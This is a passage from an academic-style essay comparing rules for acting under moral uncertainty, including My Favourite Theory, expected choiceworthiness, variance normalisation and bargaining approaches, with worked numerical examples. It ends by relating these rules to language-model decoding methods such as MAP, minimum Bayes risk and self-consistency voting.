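An obvious remedy is to add up credence by option instead of by theory. My Favourite Option does this by requiring an agent to choose the option most likely to be right. In Tracy's case, the equal distribution has a 98% chance of being right. In the daughter's case, telling her father everything has a 60% chance, no matter how many honesty views she distinguishes.

This rule still ignores stakes, so it requires going up in Gustafsson's case and never allows the daughter to ask first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the rule's verdicts depend on how we divide up the options. Suppose one honesty view required the daughter to tell her father today and the other required her to wait until tomorrow. "Tell him everything" would become two options, each with a 0.3 chance of being right, and the rule would choose silence, which has a 0.4 chance.

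My Favourite Option can also lead people in circles. MacAskill and Ord's Ursula has almost equal credence in three theories, which value four options as follows:

| Theory and credence | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (33%) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| T2 (33%) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| T3 (34%) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Ursula starts with A and accepts an offer to swap it for B, which is better on T2 and T3. She then swaps B for C, which is better on T1 and T2, and C for A′, which is better on T1 and T3. Each trade had about a two-thirds chance of being right, but A′ is worse than A on all three theories. Philosophers call this a money pump or value pump, because a series of such trades could leave her worse and worse off. If she had followed My Favourite Theory, she would have consulted only T3, moved to B and stayed there.

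If Ursula knew about all three offers in advance, she could also avoid the loss. She would see that accepting C leads to A′, which is worse than B on T2 and T3, so she would keep B. MacAskill and Ord note that this kind of foresight fails in some more complex cases.

Gustafsson uses the value pump to defend My Favourite Theory against Tracy's case. The objection that the equal distribution is 98% likely to be right relies on My Favourite Option, so it faces the same problems. The weaker principle that a theory with minuscule credence shouldn't settle the matter still leads to cycles, though less often, just as requiring a supermajority makes voting paradoxes rarer without removing them. Someone might instead object that the 98 versions of prioritarianism belong together. Gustafsson answers that if they do, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory could adopt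 it. He adds that any bias in the rule against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact weight that prioritarians give the worse off, may be justified because arbitrariness is a flaw in a moral theory.

The answer about grouping is incomplete without the right principle for grouping theories. Under one candidate, which Gustafsson takes from Tarsney, we group theories whose values we can compare, then maximise expected value within the most credible group. MacAskill and colleagues object that Tracy would still have to follow utilitarianism if none of her theories were comparable. But it is a strong assumption that 98 versions of one view can't be compared when they differ only in how much priority they give the worse off.

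MacAskill and colleagues also say their objection doesn't rely on a general ban on doing what is almost certainly wrong. They couldn't accept such a ban, because maximising expected choiceworthiness sometimes means doing something that is almost certainly a minor wrong to avoid a small risk of a terrible one.

### Gustafsson's argument against his earlier view

Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory because of a problem that arises when an agent expects her credences to change. Suppose she has credence ½ in each of T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but not which one. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to ½ + ε, where ε is again below ¼. The choice she then faces depends on which theory the paper supports.

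| | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper supports T1: up | 5 | 1 |
| Paper supports T1: down | 4 | 4 |
| Paper supports T2: up | 1 | 5 |
| Paper supports T2: down | 4 | 4 |

If she follows her favourite theory, she will go up in either case, because up is worth 5 on whichever theory the paper supports. To find out how well this plan does if T1 is true, we need the probability that the paper supports T1 given that T1 is true. Her credence in T1 after reading a paper that supports it is ½ + ε, and both the chance of such a paper and her initial credence in T1 are ½. Therefore

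P(paper supports T1 | T1) = (½ + ε) × ½ ÷ ½ = ½ + ε

If T1 is true, she gets 5 when the paper supports T1 and 1 when it misleads her, so the expected value of her plan on T1 is

(½ + ε) × 5 + (½ − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

By symmetry, the expected value on T2 is also 3 + 4ε. Since ε is below 1/4, this plan, which follows her favourite theory, is worth less on both theories than going down in both cases, which is worth 4 on either. If ε is 0.1, following her favourite theory is worth 3.4 on each.

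The formula is the same as in the single choice, where it averaged a 5 on T1 with a 1 on T2. Here both values are on the same theory, so the argument doesn't need an exchange rate between theories. The formula also explains the limit of 1/4. Going up instead of down gains one unit if the paper supports the true theory and loses three if it doesn't, so the plan is better on average only if the paper supports the true theory more than three times in four.

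Gustafsson concludes that My Favourite Theory violates the plausible principle that no one should follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory in which she has any credence. Foresight helped Ursula, but it can't help here, because the agent makes only one choice, and she makes it after reading the paper.

She could instead settle on a plan before reading the paper and stick to it, which decision theorists call resolute choice. Before she reads it, T1 recommends going up only if the paper supports T1, and T2 recommends going up only if it supports T2, so neither theory permits going up in both cases. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore moral evidence she has since received, which doesn't seem conscientious. He also sees no reason why a plan's expected value at one earlier moment should bind her later.

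The agent's options depend on which theory the paper supports, which may seem strange, but Gustafsson also gives a longer case without this feature. In that case, going down is always worth 6, while going up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and a separate chance event decides which theory gets the 7. An agent who follows her favourite theory goes up only when the theory that the paper supports gets the 7. Her plan is worth 5 + 3ε on either theory, and always going down is worth 6, so her plan does worse whenever ε is below 1/3.

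Gustafsson also considers leaving the probability that the paper supports T1 at ½ even on the supposition that T1 is true. Going up in both cases would then be worth only 3, which is even worse for My Favourite Theory. But this calculation would also count against maximising expected value. Suppose the paper raises the agent's credence in one theory to ¾, and that going up is worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, while going down is worth 2 and 6. Even if the theories share a scale, going up has the higher expected value, by 4 to 3, but the revised calculation favours always going down, by 4 to 3. Gustafsson therefore keeps the conditional probability. A defender of My Favourite Theory who also rejects maximising expected value might not be persuaded, but the revision doesn't help her either.

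### Other rules without comparisons

The same argument defeats My Favourite Option, since going up is always more likely to be right. According to the encyclopedia, Ursula's loss is a worse failure because she ends up certainly worse off, not just worse off in expectation. Gustafsson extends his argument to the Borda rule, which scores options by their rank, and to rules that rescale each theory's values so that all theories have the same range or variance over the available options. With only two options, all of these rules choose the one that is better on the more credible theory. For example, if the better option on each theory scores 1 and the worse scores 0, going up averages ½ + ε and going down averages ½ − ε.

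Rescaling over all possible options, instead of just the available ones, creates other difficulties. A world can always contain more happiness, so total utilitarianism has no best possible option and its range has no upper limit. MacAskill and colleagues handle theories with unlimited ranges by weighting possible options with a prior probability. Gustafsson objects that what someone should do now shouldn't depend on the priors she once had.

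Another approach compares all the plans that were available at the start. The Borda rule and the equal-range rule would then favour going down in both cases, but the right choice would depend partly on options that are no longer open, which Gustafsson finds implausible. He also argues that no rule without intertheoretic comparisons can escape the problem. Without them, an agent in the original 5/1/4/4 case knows only that two theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible, so it is hard to see how she could avoid following the more credible one. If she follows it and ignores options that are no longer open, she must also go up, whatever the paper supports.

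Maximising expected value avoids the problem even with an arbitrary exchange rate, if the rate stays fixed. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent counts one unit on T1 as worth ten on T2. She will go up if the paper supports T1 and down if it supports T2. This plan is worth 4.6 on T1 and 2.8 on T2, and no other plan does better on both. Gustafsson therefore thinks that maximising expected value might still be the best approach, even if its verdicts are partly arbitrary. He also leaves open the possibility that rationality requires certainty in a single moral theory, but admits that this doesn't help an uncertain person decide which one.

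## Weighing moral views by probability and stakes

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) survives the argument that led Gustafsson to give up My Favourite Theory. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = Σ (credence in T) × (choiceworthiness of A on T)

where the sum runs over every theory T in which the agent has some credence. She should choose an option with the highest total. MacAskill and Ord defend the rule only for cases in which each theory measures how much better one option is than another and those measurements are comparable across theories.

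### Susan's two decisions

MacAskill and Ord's main examples involve a doctor called Susan. Her patient Greg has one of two conditions, which she thinks are equally likely. One drug would cure the first condition but kill him if he has the second, and another would do the reverse. A third drug would almost completely cure him in either case. Susan knows that the third drug isn't the best one for Greg whichever condition he has, but it would be reckless to give him either of the others.

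Susan is also the doctor with one vial for a woman and a chimpanzee. She judges outcomes by adding up welfare, so her options have these values:

| What Susan does | Chimpanzee's welfare doesn't count (50%) | Chimpanzee's welfare counts fully (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the woman the whole vial | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Splits the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Gives the chimpanzee the whole vial | 0 | 100 | 50 |

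Splitting the vial has the highest average, but neither of Susan's theories recommends it. MacAskill and Ord therefore argue that she shouldn't accept either one. This is their reply to the philosopher Jacob Ross, who had described moral uncertainty as a question of which theories to accept.

MacAskill and Ord also argue by analogy with ordinary uncertainty. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, applies the same rule to every subject, so they see no reason to make an exception for morality. This holds even if moral truths, unlike the weather, couldn't have been otherwise, because the same is true of the 1,000th digit of π. Someone who hasn't worked out that digit should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is. They also imagine a diner who is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens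 are persons in the relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter. If empirical and moral doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which one she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) questions the analogy with gambling because two moral theories may have no common unit, whereas a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars. The paper also argues that an agent torn between theories needs a good compromise more than a good gamble. The diner's case doesn't resolve the problem of units, because both of her hypotheses agree on how wrong it is to eat a person and so already share a scale.

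### Why the average need not be a compromise

MEC averages the values that moral views give each answer, not the answers themselves. In the daughter's case, this favours asking her father first, but small changes to the example make it favour one side instead. The table shows the expected choiceworthiness of each option in the original case, in a case where she cannot ask him, and in a case where silence is worth 30 on the welfare view instead of 10.

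| What the daughter does | Original case | She can't ask him | Silence is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him everything | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Asks him first how much he wants to know | 8 | not available | 8 |
| Says nothing | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Tells him a half-truth | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If she can't ask him, MEC commits to telling him everything. The half-truth is still available and lies between the views, but it has the lowest average of any option. If silence is worth more than 20 (30, for example), MEC instead commits to silence, which is the best option according to the less credible view.

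Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain this tendency with a graph that plots each option's value on one theory against its value on another. Options that MEC ranks equally lie on a straight line, and the line's slope depends on the credences and the exchange rate between the theories. A compromise between two extreme options can therefore win only if it lies on or beyond the line joining them. In the original case, that line runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so a compromise that scores equally on both views needs at least 5 on each. The half-truth scores only 3, so it can't win at any credences. Asking first wins only while the daughter's credence in the honesty view is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.9, telling him everything averages 9 and wins.

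Newberry and Ord count this against MEC because they think an option that is tolerable on both theories can be more appropriate than either extreme, even if it falls below the line. But each point on the line corresponds to a lottery between the extremes, so an option below it, like the half-truth, is worse on both theories than some lottery. If lotteries are valued by their average value on each theory, it is hard to see why an agent should prefer such a compromise.

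### Finding a common scale

MEC's verdicts depend on how value under one moral theory compares with value under another. MacAskill and Ord admit that they find no general account of these comparisons completely plausible, but they think some comparisons are obvious. For example, utilitarianism can be compared with a variant that counts everyone's welfare except Richard Nixon's, because the two theories agree about everyone else and this gives them a common scale.

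Where moral views agree, their shared judgments can also help to estimate the stakes roughly. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. His view otherwise agrees with common-sense morality, for example about theft. MacAskill and Ord put the cost of saving a poor child's life at about $3,400. They think refusing to spend that much to remove a one-in-ten risk of a child drowning would clearly be wrong, but they are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred risk. So the stakes if Singer is right are at least 10 times, but perhaps less than 100 times, the stakes if he is wrong. Someone with 10% credence in his view should give the money, while someone with less than 1% may keep it. For credences in between, the answer depends on a more exact comparison of the stakes.

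Some theories measure stakes but have no obvious common unit. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) explains the method that MacAskill and colleagues propose for these theories, variance normalisation. It rescales each theory's values so that they have the same variance across the options, then applies MEC. The method is meant to give equally credible theories equal influence.

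In the daughter's original case, normalisation changes nothing, because each column contains the same four numbers in a different order. Multiplying the welfare column by 100 makes plain MEC switch to silence, but normalisation undoes the multiplication, so asking first still wins. The methods also disagree if only silence's welfare score rises, from 10 to 30. Plain MEC then recommends silence, while normalised MEC recommends telling him everything. The welfare scores now have a standard deviation of about 11.8, against 4.0 for the honesty scores, so normalisation divides them by about 3. After this adjustment, telling him everything averages 6, asking first 5.9, silence 4.0 and the half-truth 2.2.

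Baker objects that normalisation discards real differences in stakes. He imagines someone evenly divided between Singer's view and Dudeism, a self-described religion that advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, she should devote far more time and money to helping others than to bowling, but normalisation gives the two views equal influence over her choices.

Bad options can also distort the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals count morally. His applications have these values:

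| Proposal | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and only the first three proposals, normalisation favours disease eradication. Adding the rat experiment changes the winner to cash transfers. The experiment has no chance of funding, since cash and disease eradication are both better on either view, but its −50 widens the spread in the first column, so normalisation shrinks all the other differences there. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only after removing any option that an alternative beats on one theory and at least matches on the others. This would restore disease eradication to first place.

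### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Under MEC, a theory with high enough stakes can determine what an agent should do, however little credence the agent has in it. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In Baker's simplest example, an agent has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in an extreme one.

| | Moderate theory | Extreme theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
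| First option | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

MEC requires the second option, although she is almost certain that it is worse.

Infinite stakes cause more trouble for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.9, and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids all lies. If the absolutist theory treats a lie as infinitely wrong, lying has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so under MEC Doug must let ten people die. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting them die is infinitely wrong. Both options then come out at minus infinity, and MEC can't rank them. Giving all such theories zero credence would avoid the problem, but then no evidence could ever change Doug's mind about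 them.

MacAskill and Ord mainly reply that expected utility theory has the same problem with ordinary uncertainty, since no one can entirely rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. Any solution to that problem should also work for moral uncertainty. They also suggest that absolutism may only rank options, in which case Doug should lie under the Borda rule. Alternatively, Doug may be unsure how to compare the theories. A lie might be equally bad under both theories, instead of saving a life being equally good under both. Saving ten lives would then outweigh the lie by 99 to 1, and Doug should lie if he has at least 1/99 as much credence in this version of utilitarianism as in absolutism.

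Baker doubts that solutions from decision theory will carry over to moral uncertainty. One solution is to put an upper limit on value. But on some forms of utilitarianism, each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, without limit. A version with a limit is a different theory, and an uncertain agent should have some credence in both. Another solution is to give small probabilities less weight, for example by squaring them. This turns 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 10 billion, but a theory with large enough stakes can still dominate. Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero prevents this, but it also makes a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as good as a guaranteed penny.

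Baker takes more seriously the idea of converting choiceworthiness into a utility that levels off as the stakes rise. With a curve that never exceeds 100, the options in his example score about 9.97 and 5, so the agent follows the moderate theory. But the same curve also shrinks large differences between theories. Suppose the agent has 49% credence in one theory and 51% in its rival. One option is worth 100,000 on the first theory and nothing on the rival, while the other is worth 10,000 on the rival and nothing on the first theory. Their expected choiceworthiness is 49,000 and 5,100, but their expected utilities are about 49 and 51, so the agent chooses the second. She may also be unsure whether morality permits this kind of caution about high stakes.

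A decision-maker using MEC also cannot just leave out theories that she knows to be false. Every theory has an amplified version that ranks options in the same way for the same reasons but multiplies every value by a large number. Any argument for or against the original applies equally to the amplified version, so Baker sees little besides raw intuition to separate them. He concludes that fanaticism makes MEC significantly less plausible than rivals that avoid it.

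However, avoiding fanaticism isn't enough to show that a rule is better overall. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that, under ordinary uncertainty, every approach must either accept reckless gambles, be too timid about large gains, or make choices that run in a circle. MEC is reckless. My Favourite Option avoids recklessness, but Ursula's choices ran in a circle when she followed it.

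### Asking how much the agent cares

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes keeping the formula but replacing an option's choiceworthiness on a theory with how much the agent would desire the option if she supposed the theory to be true. These desires all belong to one person, so they can be compared without converting one theory's values into another's. She can also form them under a theory that has no numerical values, such as the Ten Commandments.

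Makins gives the example of a lottery winner with 0.4 credence in an impartial theory and 0.6 in one that favours family. Giving the money to an effective malaria charity is worth 1,000 on the first theory and 40 on the second, while giving it to relatives is worth 10 and 60. MEC therefore favours the charity by 424 to 40. But suppose her desire to give to the charity would have a strength of only 30 if the impartial theory were true, and her other desires matched the original values. The charity would then score 36 and her relatives 40.

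This lets someone resist an extreme theory without ignoring stakes altogether, but it also lets them escape a demanding theory by caring less about what it demands. Makins accepts this because he is describing instrumental rationality, which concerns how people pursue their ends, and he leaves criticism of the ends to morality. His account therefore doesn't cover how much someone ought to care about each theory.

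### Dividing a budget by credence

Another family of rules gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence, without comparing stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from a case called Torn Up. Jane wants to give away her fortune, but of the two theories she finds credible, one favours deworming pills for children abroad and the other favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money according to her credences, a principle they call Proportionality. Under this principle, someone with 60% credence in a theory should use 60% of her resources as it recommends. They note that some large donors already seem to give this way.

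MEC rarely agrees. Suppose that Jane has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, and that each theory makes a dollar for its preferred cause worth five times a dollar for the other. If she gives d per cent to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

The total rises with d, so MEC recommends putting everything into deworming, which scores 340, compared with 308 for a 60/40 split. MEC would recommend that split only if the options tied or if each cause had diminishing returns at just the right rate.

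Proportionality has trouble with choices that can't be divided. Someone with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley must still either push him or not. Dividing resources can also fail by the standards of both theories. In another of the paper's cases, a flood threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside. Splitting the bricks evenly between the shafts is a mistake similar to the daughter's half-truth, because all the animals die.

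### Delegates who bargain

One way to avoid such mistakes is to choose as an imagined parliament of moral theories would. Bostrom (2009) sketched this metaphor, and Newberry and Ord developed it. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so the daughter's parliament has 60 for honesty and 40 for welfare. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Under that rule, even a small minority could affect the result, so the majority has a reason to make concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates mustn't know this, or the 60 honesty delegates would have no reason to negotiate.

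If the delegates in the daughter's case fail to agree, they expect a 60% chance of full disclosure and a 40% chance of silence. This lottery is worth 6 on the honesty view and 4 on the welfare view, so its credence-weighted average is 5.2, the same as for spreading answers by credence. Asking first is worth 8 on both views, so every delegate has a reason to vote for it. The threat of an answer picked at random by credence helps make the delegates compromise, but picking one that way would be a poor way to answer the daughter.

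Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament can vote for A over B, B over C and C over A. They also show how earlier rules resemble voting systems. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power, and My Favourite Option resembles approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they consider permissible. MEC resembles a system in which delegates score each option and the option with the highest total wins.

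Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the debate with a formula from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, the recommended option maximises

(CW₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (CW₂ − d₂)^p₂

where CW₁ and CW₂ are its values on the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of whatever happens if they can't agree. Multiplying all of one theory's values by 100 multiplies the product by the same amount for every option, so the recommendation stays the same. A theory can't gain influence through amplification, and nobody needs an exchange rate.

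To use the formula, someone must decide what outcome counts as a failure to agree. One candidate is the lottery by credence, which sets d₁ = 6 and d₂ = 4 in the daughter's case. Asking first is her only option that is better than this lottery on both views, and it remains the best choice even if she can also choose lotteries. If silence is worth 30, the lottery by credence is worth 12 on the welfare view, so asking first, at 8, is no longer acceptable on that view. The best deal is then to ask first with a probability of about 0.79 and stay silent otherwise. In the same case, plain MEC recommended silence and normalised MEC recommended telling him everything.

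Kaczmarek and colleagues use bargaining to repair Proportionality. Their Moral Marketplace Theory gives each moral theory a share of the agent's resources, to be spent as that theory recommends unless a trade would benefit both sides. Jane's theories in Torn Up have nothing to trade, so she splits her money. But suppose she is equally torn between a theory that favours creating more people and one that favours creating fewer. Without a trade, half her money would fund fertility treatment and half contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories assign some value to malaria nets, so under the bargain she spends everything on those.

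When a choice can't be divided, each theory gets a lottery ticket instead of a share of the money. In the mineshaft case, blocking neither shaft saves some of each species, which is better on both theories than a coin toss between the shafts, so the bargain is to block neither. No such bargain is possible in the trolley case, so the lottery leaves a 10% chance that the agent pushes the man. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive, so they offer a second version, in which the agent takes the option most likely to win the lottery.

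Bargaining also depends on which decisions we consider together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on preventing human extinction or helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | utilitarian 10, common-sense −10 | utilitarian 9, common-sense 9 |
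| Help homeless people | utilitarian −9, common-sense −9 | utilitarian −10, common-sense 10 |

If Jenny considers both choices together, a trade between the theories is possible. She lets two die, which matters more on the common-sense view, and spends the money on preventing extinction, which matters more on the utilitarian view. If she considers the choices separately, no trade is possible, and the formula recommends a fair coin toss for each. MEC recommends the sensible combination either way. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent should consider whatever plans she can decide on now, and Jenny can easily decide on both choices at once. This reply helps less when related decisions arrive one at a time without warning.

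Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a more favourable conclusion from the published version of their paper, that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to MEC.

### When splitting differs from randomising

Suppose two theories favour different charities. On each theory, giving the whole budget to the favoured charity is worth 10 and giving it nothing is worth 0. If value rises in proportion to money, a 60/40 split is worth 6 on one theory and 4 on the other. A lottery with a 60% chance of giving the whole budget to the first charity and a 40% chance of giving it to the second has the same expected values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula therefore ranks the split and the lottery equally. They doubt that people who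 like to split donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin, and they count this against the formula.

Diminishing returns favour splitting. If value rises with the square root of the money, the split is worth about 7.7 and 6.3, while the lottery is still worth 6 and 4. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a similar donor and assumes that, on each theory, a guaranteed donation is at least as good as a gamble with the same average. Under that assumption, splitting is never worse than randomising. The difference can be large, as in the case of Susan's vial. A coin toss between her patients would be worth 25 if the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't count and 75 if it does, while splitting the vial is worth 49 and 98 respectively.

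Randomising is better when half of something is worth much less than half as much as the whole, as with the bricks in the mineshafts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that if many people randomise independently, the population will almost certainly be split. An assistant that spreads its answers also produces a split across many daughters, but one family's disclosure doesn't make up for another's silence the way one donation can complement another.

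## Comparing learning objectives with rules for moral uncertainty

Loss functions seem to correspond closely to rules for moral uncertainty. A model that settles on its most probable answer resembles an agent who follows My Favourite Theory, and a model that learns an average resembles one who maximises expected choiceworthiness (MEC). Nobody appears to have published the whole comparison, only parts of it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) matches credence with probability, choiceworthiness with utility, and MEC with maximising expected utility. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) treats each theory's choiceworthiness as a reward for a learning agent, which must find a compromise between several rewards instead of maximising one.

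Choosing the most probable answer closely matches My Favourite Theory. Averaging answers is more like splitting a budget in proportion to credence than like maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which rarely recommends such a split.

### Choosing one output from a distribution

Decoding rules resemble rules for moral uncertainty more closely than training objectives do. Both kinds of rule use probabilities to make a single choice, whereas training shapes the probabilities themselves.

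Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding picks the most probable output. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picks the output with the highest expected utility. If x is the prompt, h a candidate output and P the model's probability, then

MAP picks the h with the highest P(h | x)

MBR picks the h with the highest Σ P(y | x) × u(h, y)

The sum runs over every output y that the model might give, and u(h, y) is the benefit of choosing h if y is the ideal answer. This is the formula for expected choiceworthiness, with P(y | x) in place of the credence in a theory and u(h, y) in place of the option's choiceworthiness on that theory.

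Eikema and Aziz point out in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that MAP is a kind of MBR in which u is 1 when h matches y exactly and 0 otherwise, so the sum reduces to P(h | x). Similarly, if every moral theory gave its preferred option a value of 1 and every other option 0, MEC would choose the option most likely to be right, as My Favourite Option does. My Favourite Theory can choose differently only when several theories prefer the same option.

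Majority voting among a model's answers illustrates the difference. In self-consistency, a model writes out its reasoning and a final answer many times, and the most common final answer is selected. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) classes this as MBR with a utility that checks whether the final answers match and ignores the reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the equivalence is exact. Suppose a model answers the daughter's question ten times. Six answers recommend telling her father everything, three because he needs the truth to make his own choices and three because keeping it from him is deceit. The other four recommend silence because his welfare comes first. A vote on final answers selects telling him everything, as My Favourite Option would, but a vote on lines of argument selects silence, as My Favourite Theory would, because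 the welfare argument is the most common.

No one can add up utilities over every possible text, so MBR usually works with a sample. The model writes, say, 30 answers, and a program scores each one against all the others. Even with a perfect utility function, MBR can choose only one of these answers. If the model recommends asking the father first in 2% of its answers, a sample of 30 will include that advice only about 45% of the time.

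### The inadequacy of the mode

Research on machine translation had already found weaknesses in MAP. Earlier studies found that the most probable translation under a model was often an empty string, and many researchers blamed the models or their training. Eikema and Aziz attributed much of the problem to MAP. They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 translations of each test sentence. For sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations in a sample covered 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Sinhala and Nepali sentences from other sources, they covered less than 1%. Beam search, the usual approximation to MAP, produced one of the 1,000 sampled translations for only 4.8% to 8.4% of those sentences.

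When probability is this spread out, you can learn little about the rest of the distribution from its mode. In 1,000 samples, an empty string and 999 different sensible translations might each appear once. They would be equally frequent, but the sensible translations would have higher expected utility because they resemble one another and the empty string resembles none of them.

With 30 samples per sentence, MBR had mixed results. On text from other sources, it scored 26.0 against 24.3 for beam search on the Sinhala and Nepali pairs, but 34.4 against 37.1 on the German pairs. The comparison slightly favoured MBR, because MBR chose its translations using the same metric that graded them.

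A favourite theory can be as unrepresentative as the most probable translation. Tracy's favourite had only 2% of her credence, and all her other theories agreed with one another and disagreed with it. The translation results show that being the most probable of many options means little, though they don't show that her favourite theory is wrong.

### Answers between the peaks

MBR has its own problems when the plausible answers fall into separate groups. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) illustrates them with a two-peaked target. If utility is minus the squared error, the best output is the mean, which was −0.6 for the answers clustered around −3 (full disclosure) and 3 (silence). If MBR could choose only sampled answers, it would choose the one nearest to −0.6, at the inner edge of the disclosure cluster.

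They contrast squared error with a utility that fades as two answers get further apart, known as a radial basis function. A common form is

u(h, y) = exp(−(h − y)² / 2w²)

where w sets how far away an answer can be and still count. With w = 0.5, the best output is −3, the centre of the larger cluster. With w = 10, it is about −0.66, because the formula behaves like squared error when w is much larger than the distances involved. The decision rule and the model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so changing one number in the utility function is enough to turn a commitment into a blend.

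To test MBR on language, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets containing 350,000 answers in total. Each set mixed different emotions, different formats or different conversational purposes, such as asking a question and making an offer. They called a choice cluster-optimal if MBR would still have selected it after they discarded every answer of a different kind. With BERTScore and BLEURT, two standard measures of similarity between texts, only 36.3% and 48.3% of MBR's choices, respectively, were cluster-optimal.

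One example involves a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt's instruction is to give either troubleshooting steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR chose a reply that was fairly similar to everything in the sample but broke the instruction by mixing the two.

The first of three remedies ignores similarities below a cut-off, the second sorts answers into clusters and applies MBR within the largest, and the third gives more weight to comparisons between answers of the same kind. On MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions, the cut-off raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%. The other gains were smaller, and in the test's longer conversations the cut-off lowered the win rate from 71.3% to 70.0%. The cut-off also improved cluster optimality the least, so its large gain in win rate is weak evidence that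 cluster optimality makes answers better.

The measure also rests on Eikema and colleagues' assumption that a speaker first decides what kind of answer to give and then words it, so a good output should be the best of its kind. This assumption suits the router case. But if the only kinds were answers from the honesty view and answers from the welfare view, asking the father first would fail the test, because it isn't the best answer under either view. Eikema and colleagues accept that an answer between clusters is sometimes appropriate, for example when the model gives some probability to replies that mention both possibilities.

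### The same formula with different inputs

*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes MBR as choosing the output at the centre of the samples, where more similar outputs count as closer together. MEC instead depends on how good an answer would be if a given view were correct, and an answer can be good on both views without resembling what either recommends. The table shows the same formula applied to the daughter's options twice, once with invented similarity scores and once with the original choiceworthiness scores.

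| Candidate answer | Similarity to "tell him everything" (60%) | Similarity to "say nothing" (40%) | Average similarity | Average choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him everything | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 6 |
| Ask him first | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Say nothing | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 4 |
| Tell him a half-truth | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 3 |

The half-truth has the highest average similarity, because it borrows from both of the common answers, but the lowest average choiceworthiness. Asking first has the lowest average similarity and the highest average choiceworthiness. MBR therefore matches MEC only if its utility function measures moral value. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) finds that even in ordinary text generation, performance depends mainly on which metric serves as the utility function.

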